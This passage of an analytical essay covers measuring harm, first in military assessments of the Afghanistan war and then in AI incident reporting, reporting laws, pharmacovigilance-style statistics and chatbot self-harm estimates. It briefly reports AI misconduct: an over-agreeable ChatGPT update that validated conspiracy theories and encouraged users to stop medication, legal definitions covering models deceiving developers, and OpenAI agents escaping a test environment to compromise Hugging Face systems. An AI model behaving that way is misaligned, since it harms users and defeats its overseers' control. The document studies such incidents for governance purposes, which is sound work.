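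The form had a small box for the level and left most of the page for the reasons and any exceptions. A final box was for the main obstacles and opportunities, and commands were instructed not to treat it as an average of the ratings. A command could skip anything it felt unable to judge. Each commander also wrote a one- or two-page letter directly to Allen. The assessment group saw the letter only if the command had no objection.

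The written definitions addressed a known weakness of free prose. New units tended to arrive, declare that things were worse than their predecessors had reported, and then describe steady improvement until they went home. The next unit then did the same. Schroden calls this the "saw tooth" effect. A fixed definition makes it harder for a unit to move the baseline unnoticed, though the unit can still be too optimistic.

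For each task, headquarters produced a slide showing every command's rating as a separate dot, the wording of the relevant definitions, and selected comments. The assessment group added its own overall rating after reading all the returns. Headquarters did not average the commands' ratings. If two commands had rated security at level 1 and two at level 5, the average would have been 3, a level none of them had reported, while the slide would have shown the split. The commands also had some reason to be careful, since they knew that others would see and challenge their ratings.

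For the other half of the process, staff at ISAF headquarters answered seven strategic questions in prose. The questions were classified, but Schroden says they resembled those Congress asked the commander, such as whether the Afghan forces could secure the country. The staff had to support assertions with facts, and a reader was supposed to reach roughly the same conclusion from the same evidence. They also had to say what was impeding progress, how much risk it posed to NATO's goal, and whether they expected progress, setbacks or no change over the next six months.

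The cycle ran every quarter:

1. Sixty days before the commander's conference, the assessment group warned everyone that a request was coming. It issued the request at 45 days and collected the answers at 30.
2. Working groups spent two weeks arguing over the answers and ranking the problems by their risk to the mission. In January 2012 they found 11 that posed a high or extremely high risk, and the chief of staff sent the top five to the conference.
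3. The conference opened with about an hour of presentation, followed by four or five hours of discussion.
4. In the following week, the staff turned Allen's decisions into orders. A week later they reviewed how the process itself had gone.

Schroden calls the process a best practice and reports that its first five rounds, from January 2012 to January 2013, led senior leaders to act, and that Allen kept using it throughout his command. Connable, who spent several weeks with the group in January 2012 reviewing the process with Downes-Martin, wrote that most of ISAF's changes had been positive. This is fairly good evidence that Allen found the assessments useful, which RAND's interviewees had not said of the earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence that the assessments were right, and the main account comes from one of the process's designers.

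The process was also layered only near the top. It collected judgments from the commands just below ISAF, so a district officer's view reached Allen only if those commands included it. The commands were also assessing their own work, which Schroden concedes looks like "grading their own homework". He replies that people are often more open with an internal team than with outside inspectors, and that the group put the same questions to several commands and staff sections so that no single one could determine the result. He also admits that the quality of the answers could vary and that the process depended on a few skilled people, with a core team of three or four.

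### Comparison, cost and candour

Narratives are harder to compare than numbers. Two officers describing the same district a year apart may choose different subjects, and a reader cannot tell whether the district has changed or only the author has. Asking fixed questions with open answers helps somewhat. White describes a framework that British and American forces began using in Helmand province in 2009. Under it, they asked villagers four questions: whether the village's population had changed in the past year, what its most important problems were, who could solve them, and what should be done first. Villagers could answer in their own words, and a reader could still compare the answers from one year to the next. Some users complained, however, that being interviewed affected what villagers said.

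It would take less work to start each report with the previous author's main judgment and have the new author say whether it still holds. Anyone who read two reports in a row would then easily see the saw-tooth pattern.

No commander would read every report, because it would take too long. South Vietnam had about 12,000 hamlets, with 50 to 200 in a district, so there would have been roughly 60 to 240 districts. Four pages from each district would come to between 240 and 960 pages a month, which would take 8 to 32 hours to read at two minutes a page, not counting the province reports.

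But a commander who trusts the summaries can read those and spot-check the reports beneath them. If one summary in ten misrepresents its reports, checking ten summaries at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one that does (1 − 0.9¹⁰). People may also write summaries more carefully if they know someone checks them. A national score can't be checked this way unless someone has kept the local reports behind it.

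Candour is the hardest problem, because a layered report depends on the honesty of the people who write it. Livieratos interviewed officers who had worked on strategy and assessment at US Special Operations Command. One said that assessments in Afghanistan had served to help the commander "tell his story" to headquarters and Congress, not to inform him. A former Special Forces officer said that leaving impressive items such as body counts off the briefing slides was risky for one's career. The command's personnel roughly doubled between 2001 and 2020, while the military as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Flattering assessments may have contributed to this growth, though demand for special forces would probably have risen after 2001 anyway.

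Some of the optimism may be sincere. In a U.S. Army War College podcast (Connable, Wesley and Danaraj, 2023), one speaker recalled a serving officer on the White House staff telling the president that the military believed it could achieve anything but was "overoptimistic" about what it was achieving. This is only an anecdote, but it fits a profession that trains people to complete whatever mission they are given. Sincere optimism would be harder for a layered system to correct than dishonesty, because if every author is too optimistic, the province's judgment will seem to confirm the district's.

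Two safeguards can reduce the problem. One is to require every report to state what its author does not know, so that admitting ignorance becomes routine. If an officer leaves that part blank month after month, that is also informative. The other is to record dissent under the dissenter's name instead of negotiating it away, as ISAF partly did by showing each command's rating separately. Both take little effort, but neither does much to correct a belief that everyone in the organisation shares.

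Independent authors seem more promising for that. Livieratos suggests that parts of the inspector general's office or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could assess strategy for each of the military's major commands. He also explains that this might disappoint, because the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction challenged the military's reports of progress but lacked the generals' visibility and public support, and elected officials had little incentive to prefer its conclusions. Secrecy is another obstacle. General McChrystal pushed to release ISAF's assessments to academics, think tanks and the press, but senior decision-makers overruled him.

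Schroden's point about openness is a reason not to rely on outsiders alone, since people may tell them less than they would tell an internal team. An organisation could have insiders write the reports and an independent group add its own view before the reports reach senior leaders.

### Scoring old forecasts

A judgment about how a war is going usually implies a prediction that people can check later. In its 2013 defence authorisation act, Congress asked for an independent assessment of the war in Afghanistan. A team led by Schroden at CNA, a non-profit research organisation, delivered one in January 2014. Almost five years later, *Five Years Ago, We Assessed the War in Afghanistan for Congress* (Schroden, 2018) compared the assessment's main conclusions with what had happened since.

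| Judgment in January 2014 | Position by December 2018 |
|---|---|
| The Taliban will become a greater threat in 2015–2018, expanding in the countryside and encircling key cities | The government's control of territory had fallen from 66% in May 2016 to 56% in July 2018, and the Taliban had effectively surrounded at least six provincial capitals |
| Afghan forces will need foreign support and advisers through at least 2018 | They still did, and seemed years from managing alone |
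| The Afghan forces will cost $5–6 billion a year | The main US fund for them, which covered most of the cost, received $4.92 billion for 2019 |
| Al-Qaeda is unlikely to become a substantial threat again if counterterrorism pressure continues | It had not, but a branch of Islamic State had grown to several thousand fighters |
| Afghanistan needs about 373,400 security personnel | Reported strength had dropped from around 370,000 to about 312,000 |
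| A negotiated settlement becomes much more likely in 2019–2023 if Afghan forces succeed through 2018 | Talks had increased, but the Taliban were gaining ground |

Schroden concluded that the team had been largely right about the threat, the costs and the slow development of the Afghan forces, but had failed to foresee the rise of Islamic State or the army's inability to replace the soldiers it lost. The first judgment in the table is the most impressive, because the coalition assumed at the time that the threat would decline. The CNA team disagreed and was right, so it cannot have succeeded just by repeating the official view. This suggests that its judgment contained real information.

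The review is still a weak test of the team's forecasts. Schroden was reviewing his own team's work, and teams whose forecasts went badly may be less willing to publish a review. The original judgments used words such as "likely" without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the team was overconfident. Some were also conditional. The forecast of a settlement depended on Afghan forces holding off the insurgency, and by 2018 they were already losing ground, so it is debatable whether the condition was ever met.

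Later events tested some of the review's newer judgments. Schroden had written that the Taliban could not conquer the country while the coalition kept providing money and military help, and that Afghan forces would need such help for at least another five to ten years. The coalition withdrew in 2021, and the government and its forces rapidly collapsed. That fits both statements, although neither was a forecast of the withdrawal or the speed of the collapse.

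ISAF could have scored its forecasts more exactly. Its staff answered seven strategic questions in each of five rounds, and each answer included a forecast of progress, setbacks or no change over six months. An outside reader could have scored all 35 forecasts by the summer of 2013. A fair assessment would also compare the results with a simple rule, such as always answering "no change", since that rule might be quite accurate in a slow war.

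If the forecasts are probabilities, the marker could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An officer who gives progress a 90% chance and sees none scores 0.81, while a colleague who said 60% scores 0.36. Because confident errors are penalized heavily, an officer's overconfident optimism will show in the scores over many forecasts, however well the officer writes.

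Forecasts can be scored only if someone keeps them after their authors have left. According to Livieratos, leaders at Special Operations Command were mostly unconcerned with what had happened before they took command, and nobody was truly responsible for checking how well past strategy had worked.

### Why practice keeps swinging

Mushen and Schroden compare the history of military assessment to a pendulum swinging between numbers and judgment. Robert McNamara brought the data-centred methods he had used at Ford to the Pentagon, but by the end of the Vietnam War disenchanted leaders had dismissed the approach. The military returned to commanders' estimates for the rest of the Cold War. Faster computers and new theories of high-technology warfare then revived faith in measurement, until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan undermined it again.

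Mushen and Schroden attribute the swings to several causes, including how much fighting the United States was doing, advances in technology, and business fashions, so the swings were not fair tests of the two methods. They also find that some recent commanders chose metrics and shaped assessments to suit the message they wanted to send to the public and to policymakers, which a commander can do with either method.

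The military services are still working on the problem. When ISAF redesigned its assessment process, Schroden found that most military manuals contained little or nothing on how to carry out assessments. In April 2026, the US Marine Corps and the other services published a joint manual with techniques for building assessments into planning and operations (US Marine Corps, 2026).

Frequent changes of method also make it harder to learn which method works. ISAF changed its approach with nearly every commander, and the US Agency for International Development was introducing another one in Afghanistan by 2013, according to White. Each change interrupted both the series of numbers and the series of written judgments that somebody might have scored. Five quarterly rounds under Allen showed that a commander would use such a process, but judging whether its forecasts were better than those of the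 old scores would have required running both side by side for years.

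## Incident reports and what a count of them shows

Nobody knows how many AI harms go unreported, so someone who counts incident reports has no list of what the count misses, whereas the district advisers in Vietnam knew which hamlets they had not visited. The probability that a harm is reported depends on several things that have to happen before it becomes a record.

### From a harm to a record

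A harm appears in a public database only if:

1. Somebody notices it.
2. They attribute it to an AI system.
3. They decide to report it.
4. It meets the recipient's definition of an incident.
5. The recipient publishes it.

The reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing each step. If half of all harms pass the first step, 40% of those pass the second, 20% the third and half each of the last two, then 1% reach the database. Suppose a famous lawsuit makes people quicker to suspect AI and more willing to complain, raising the second figure to 60% and the third to 30%. Now 2.25% of harms reach the database, so the count more than doubles even though the system is no more dangerous. These figures are invented, since hardly anyone has measured the real ones.

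People can fail to notice even a serious harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone whom an algorithm refuses a loan may be unable to tell that the refusal was unfair until they can compare their case with other people's. Automatic detectors miss incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even when people notice a harm, they may not trace it to an AI system. A patient who gets the wrong dose may blame the doctor, unaware that software drafted the doctor's notes.

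Better data exist on the decision to report. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a product that listens to medical appointments and writes them up. At a large US hospital system, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025, and they could comment on any note inside the app. They left 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third.

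Such uneven reporting affects what the reports seem to be about. Roughly 17% of the safety-related comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a great deal. The comments show that the scribe made errors in sleep medicine, but not that it was worse there than elsewhere. Silence from the other 415 doctors doesn't mean that their notes were fine either, since a doctor can correct an error without telling anyone.

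Definitions can change a count just as much. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. A database that includes near misses would have recorded more than five times as many incidents there as one that includes only incidents that caused harm.

### Where the reports go

Four kinds of collection matter most for AI, and each misses different harms.

| Collection | Where its records come from | What it tends to miss |
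|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, which editors review | Harms that never become news |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Automated searches of news media | The same |
| Confidential reports to authorities | Mostly companies with a legal duty | Anything below the legal threshold |
| Direct reports from users | People who use a particular product | Harms that users cannot see or do not bother to report |

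The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, while the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses a definition based on harm that has occurred. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure exist, but neither has a consistent unit to count. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of a record about the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. That counts as one incident however many faces the police scanned, and so does a single car crash. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that one model causes in many separate products, should count once or many times.

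Users can reveal failures that a developer did not anticipate. In April 2025, people complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this failure affected almost everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that reports of failures affecting only a small group of users may never spread this way.

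A formal channel depends less on what goes viral, and the company can investigate each report. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how clinicians using a documentation agent left over 107 comments in about three months. The project team linked each comment to an investigation and an outcome. Possible outcomes included a fix, a longer technical investigation, and "customer education", for cases where the software had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. Counting every comment as a failure would wrongly include the cases where the software had worked as designed.

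Regulators usually hear about fewer problems than companies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had had problems with products had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

### What the law requires companies to report

Governments have begun to oblige AI companies to report some incidents. If the companies comply, reporting no longer depends on whether a journalist takes an interest. The main European and American duties are these:

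| Law | Who must report | First report due | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
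| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the New York deadline and adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which supplements Article 55, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories also agree to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 sets the same limits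 for infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm, and lets a provider send an incomplete report first.

The duty in Article 73 will probably have little effect until at least December 2027. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, it moved the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its start date may not have moved. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems those are.

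All these laws leave out most harms. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. California's "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
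- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A combined count of incident reports from the EU and California would have no clear meaning, because the two places require reports of different incidents. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a user's suicide. If the developer's model falls under Article 55, this could be a serious incident in the EU, where the definition includes indirect causes of a death. In California, it would probably not be reportable unless the developer had lost control of the model. Deception that harms nobody may be reportable in California but not in the EU.

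Whether an incident is reportable can depend on how the law is worded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. California officials decided not to treat the breach as reportable, which is understandable because much of the state's definition requires death or injury. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it required even this one. If lawyers disagree about an event this prominent, companies will probably reach different conclusions about less prominent ones, and some differences between their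 incident counts will reflect the legal advice they received.

In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This suggests that the Commission could not work out the total from the reports it had received.

No single authority receives all the reports. In the EU, the AI Office receives reports on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and makes it a recipient of serious incident reports. National authorities will handle many of the other high-risk systems. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests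 but requires the office to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it stops outside researchers from checking for duplicates or matching reports to usage.

### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices its designers have to make.

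| Dimension | Options | What the industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | One system rarely achieves both, because fines discourage candid reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies and others; regulators or other bodies | Several channels together find more |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not cover both safety and rights |
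| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses are far more common than harms and teach a lot |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandates suit severe harms, and voluntary channels can cover the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear reprisals, but investigators cannot easily follow up anonymous reports |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Fragmented systems make it hard to combine data |

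American aviation has a widely admired voluntary system for reporting incidents. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received over 2 million reports since 1975, a number that mostly reflects how willing aviation workers are to report rather than how dangerous flying is. An AI company with a good internal reporting channel might likewise receive more reports than a careless rival, and a regulator that rewarded low counts would encourage the company to close the channel.

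Copying the aviation system's design does not guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

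One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At that rate, the number of reports is close to the number of collisions. Analysts of AI incidents have no comparable estimate for any major type of harm.

The wording of reporting rules matters in other industries too. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This is some evidence that a tighter definition can change companies' behaviour as well as the number of incidents they report.

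Wei and Heim looked for common practices and did not weigh the costs of reporting systems against their benefits, so their study is more useful for identifying design problems than for judging whether a given system would make AI safer. In the 2026 version, they found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

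Sidhu and colleagues find that AI still lacks much of what the older industries rely on. They consider the absence of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting the most significant gap. There is also no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses. Even the reporting forms can be ambiguous. The European Commission's template, for example, asks for an incident's "end date" without specifying whether that means the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so an analyst can find interesting cases in it but cannot reliably say which kinds are becoming more common.

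### Missing evidence and missing monitoring

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used public reports to study whether companies meet their obligations after releasing AI systems. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they selected 480 incidents that occurred between 2020 and 2026. They used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance with the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary American framework.

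In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires of providers after release. The results differed sharply by who had discovered the problem:

| Who detected the incident | Incidents | Rated fully or partly compliant on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders | 456 | 5.3% |

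Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may contribute to better compliance, but warn that the internal group is small and probably unrepresentative. A more basic problem is that their method judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident was detected. An incident that a company's own monitoring caught was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring almost by definition, and much of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3% may come from the scoring.

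The 77.1% figure is also weak evidence of how many companies monitor their systems. A company's monitoring might catch 900 of 1,000 failures before anyone outside notices, and journalists might learn of ten of the other 100. All ten public records would describe a failure that outsiders discovered, and few would mention the monitoring that caught the 900. In a database of such records, a company that catches 90% of its failures would look as if it had no monitoring.

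An incident report that doesn't mention monitoring is good evidence that there was none only if reports usually mention monitoring when it exists. Suppose that reports mention no monitoring in 95% of incidents where there was none, and in 70% of incidents where there was some. Someone who initially thought monitoring and no monitoring equally likely should, after reading a report that mentions none, raise their estimate of the chance that there was none only from 50% to about 58% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)).

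The study also treats missing evidence inconsistently. For the data-protection law, it classed 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence, but for the AI Act's monitoring rule it described the 77.1% as non-compliant. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so these incidents cannot be breaches of them. Companies may well monitor their systems badly, but an analyst would need their logs and records to find out. The study does show that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents in this sample, so an analyst who relies on the public database is mostly studying what outsiders can see.

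### Comparing one system's reports with others'

Drug-safety analysts have long worked with reports whose coverage they do not know. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the same share for other products. Suppose a chatbot has 200 reports, of which 30 concern self-harm, while other chatbots have 1,000 reports, of which 50 do:

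proportional reporting ratio = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

Self-harm makes up three times as large a share of this chatbot's reports. A common rule in drug safety flags a product when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the harm, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 27, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

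The ratio is attractive because it needs no figure for exposure. If users of one chatbot are twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the extra reports cancel out. But the ratio is easily distorted when only some kinds of report change, as these variations on the example show:

| Situation | This chatbot | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 of 200 | 50 of 1,000 | 3.0 |
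| The developer fixes a bug behind 100 unrelated complaints | 30 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 6.0 |
| A lawsuit had tripled self-harm reports about this chatbot, and the analyst removes the extra ones | 10 of 180 | 50 of 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Another chatbot in the comparison group attracts 100 more self-harm reports | 30 of 200 | 150 of 1,100 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the ratio doubles even though the developer has improved the product. In the last row, the presence of a dangerous competitor masks the signal. Reports also depend on who uses the product. A chatbot that many people turn to in a crisis may have more self-harm reports even if it handles those conversations well.

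A chatbot can have a high ratio even if its rate of self-harm reports is lower than other chatbots' rate. If this chatbot had 100 million conversations and the others together also had 100 million, it would have 0.3 self-harm reports per million conversations and the others 0.5. Its ratio is 3 only because it receives few complaints about anything else. Drug-safety analysts therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, and AI regulators should do the same. Regulators would also need all the reports to use the same harm categories, and reports in AI databases do not yet do so.

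### Pooling reports about one system

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a more deliberate approach called aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use or are affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it. An organiser pools the reports as they arrive, looks for patterns, and acts when a pattern meets a condition for action. The organiser could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The developer knows most about the system and can fix it, but can also ignore or conceal the findings. Outside bodies are more independent, but they have less information and often lack stable funding.

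Looking for patterns across reports differs from handling individual complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond to each one, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action that began with a pattern across complaints. VAERS, the US vaccine-reporting system, is used to look for patterns and has revealed previously unknown side effects.

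Dai, Gradu and colleagues developed a statistical test for such a system. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If a group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, then its risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The organiser can repeat the test after every report because the threshold is adjusted for repeated testing and for the number of groups compared. Without this adjustment, an organiser who checked many groups every day would eventually flag one by chance.

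The test was tried on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the reports split into 29 groups by age and sex, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the threshold. In real time, it would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

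The result is encouraging, but the test had advantages that an AI regulator would often lack. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They could also estimate each group's share of vaccinations from government records, whereas outsiders rarely know who uses a chatbot. The conclusion also depends on an assumption about how much more readily one group reports than another, and the reports alone are not enough to confirm it.

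The nearest thing to a trial for AI is the study of medical scribes. Dai, Huang and colleagues set aside comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong drug names and doses. Doctors also reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses and confused what patients said with what their relatives said. A hospital can act on findings like these, for example by telling doctors to check every dose, but the study did not test whether doing so reduces harm. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

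A hospital could learn much more by also checking a random sample of notes, including those of doctors who never comment. If reviewers found a medication error in 10 of 500 notes, the 50,123 appointments would contain about 1,000 such errors. The 72 comments would then represent roughly 7% of the errors, giving the hospital a first estimate of its own reporting probability.

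## Exposure and the rate of harm

A hospital that knows how many appointments it has had can turn a count of errors into a rate, but most counts of AI incidents come without a figure for how much the systems were used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can assure its safety. That may be right, but recorded incidents grew about 2.4-fold over those two years, and if the use of AI grew faster, as it may have, the rate of recorded incidents fell.

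### Choosing a denominator

An analyst can measure exposure in users, conversations, miles, automated decisions or people at risk. The choice can reverse a conclusion, as in this invented comparison of two chatbots:

| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Conversations per user per year | 300 | 20 |
| Harms per year | 600 | 100 |
| Harms per million users | 600 | 100 |
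| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 5 |

The companion app is six times as dangerous as the other product per user, but less than half as dangerous per conversation. A parent deciding whether a child should have the app needs the per-user rate, while an engineer comparing the quality of the two products' replies would probably want the per-conversation rate.

A good denominator also excludes occasions when the harm could not have happened. If people start asking a chatbot a billion more coding questions a year, its self-harm failures per conversation will fall, even though no vulnerable user is safer. An analyst can avoid this by counting only conversations where a user mentions suicide or self-harm, but those are much harder to count.

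Published rates cannot always be converted from one denominator to another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the 0.15% figure for weekly users and estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Only the second figure includes implicit signs, so the two differ in what they count as well as in their denominators.

### Estimating two trends

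In the four-part question that Mengesha and colleagues use, the subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst estimates both for two successive periods and places each estimate in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly |
| 2 | Several partial sources, which the analyst combines |
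| 3 | Experts, who give a plausible range |
| 4 | Nowhere: the analyst abstains |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Analysts should abstain if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows a government which data to collect. For example, they reached no verdict on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Fewer than ten cases a year are known. Seven federal agencies made about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs.

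If both estimates are good enough, the direction of the two trends determines the category:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching closely |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed | Receding: continue the current strategy |

These labels describe the direction of change in a harm, not its scale. A harm can be "mitigating" while its total grows every year, and a "receding" harm can still be very large. The method also compares only two periods, so it misses a harm that rises sharply in March and falls by June.

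### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. They found no authoritative source and combined partial ones (Tier 2):

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled the gaps by assuming steady growth.
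2. They assumed that 18% of these users were American, then scaled the number up to cover other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they derived from OpenAI's figures: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

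| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the category is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues write the fall in the rate as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The fraction should be 1.7/3, though the error does not affect the category.

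The rate looks very different when the denominator is the US population of roughly 340 million. There were about 7 undesired conversations per 1,000 residents in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the two main incident databases for the same harm, with very different results:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
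| Harms described in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 3 |

The increase to at least 10,014 harms comes almost entirely from two records. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. This figure measures exposure, but the language model doing the counting classified it as harm, so OpenAI's decision to publish it made the year look thousands of times worse. The individual cases are more trustworthy, but they are far too few to support conclusions about millions of conversations.

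Mengesha and colleagues assumed a 95% chance that the true harm figure was within a factor of two of their estimate, and the same chance that the true exposure was within a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

Most of the 31.6% assigned to "unclassifiable" comes from an adjustment the method makes whenever the draws disagree about a trend's direction. With these inputs, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and only 4% are flat before the adjustment, so the 31.6% is not the chance that the rate barely changed.

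### What the falling rate rests on

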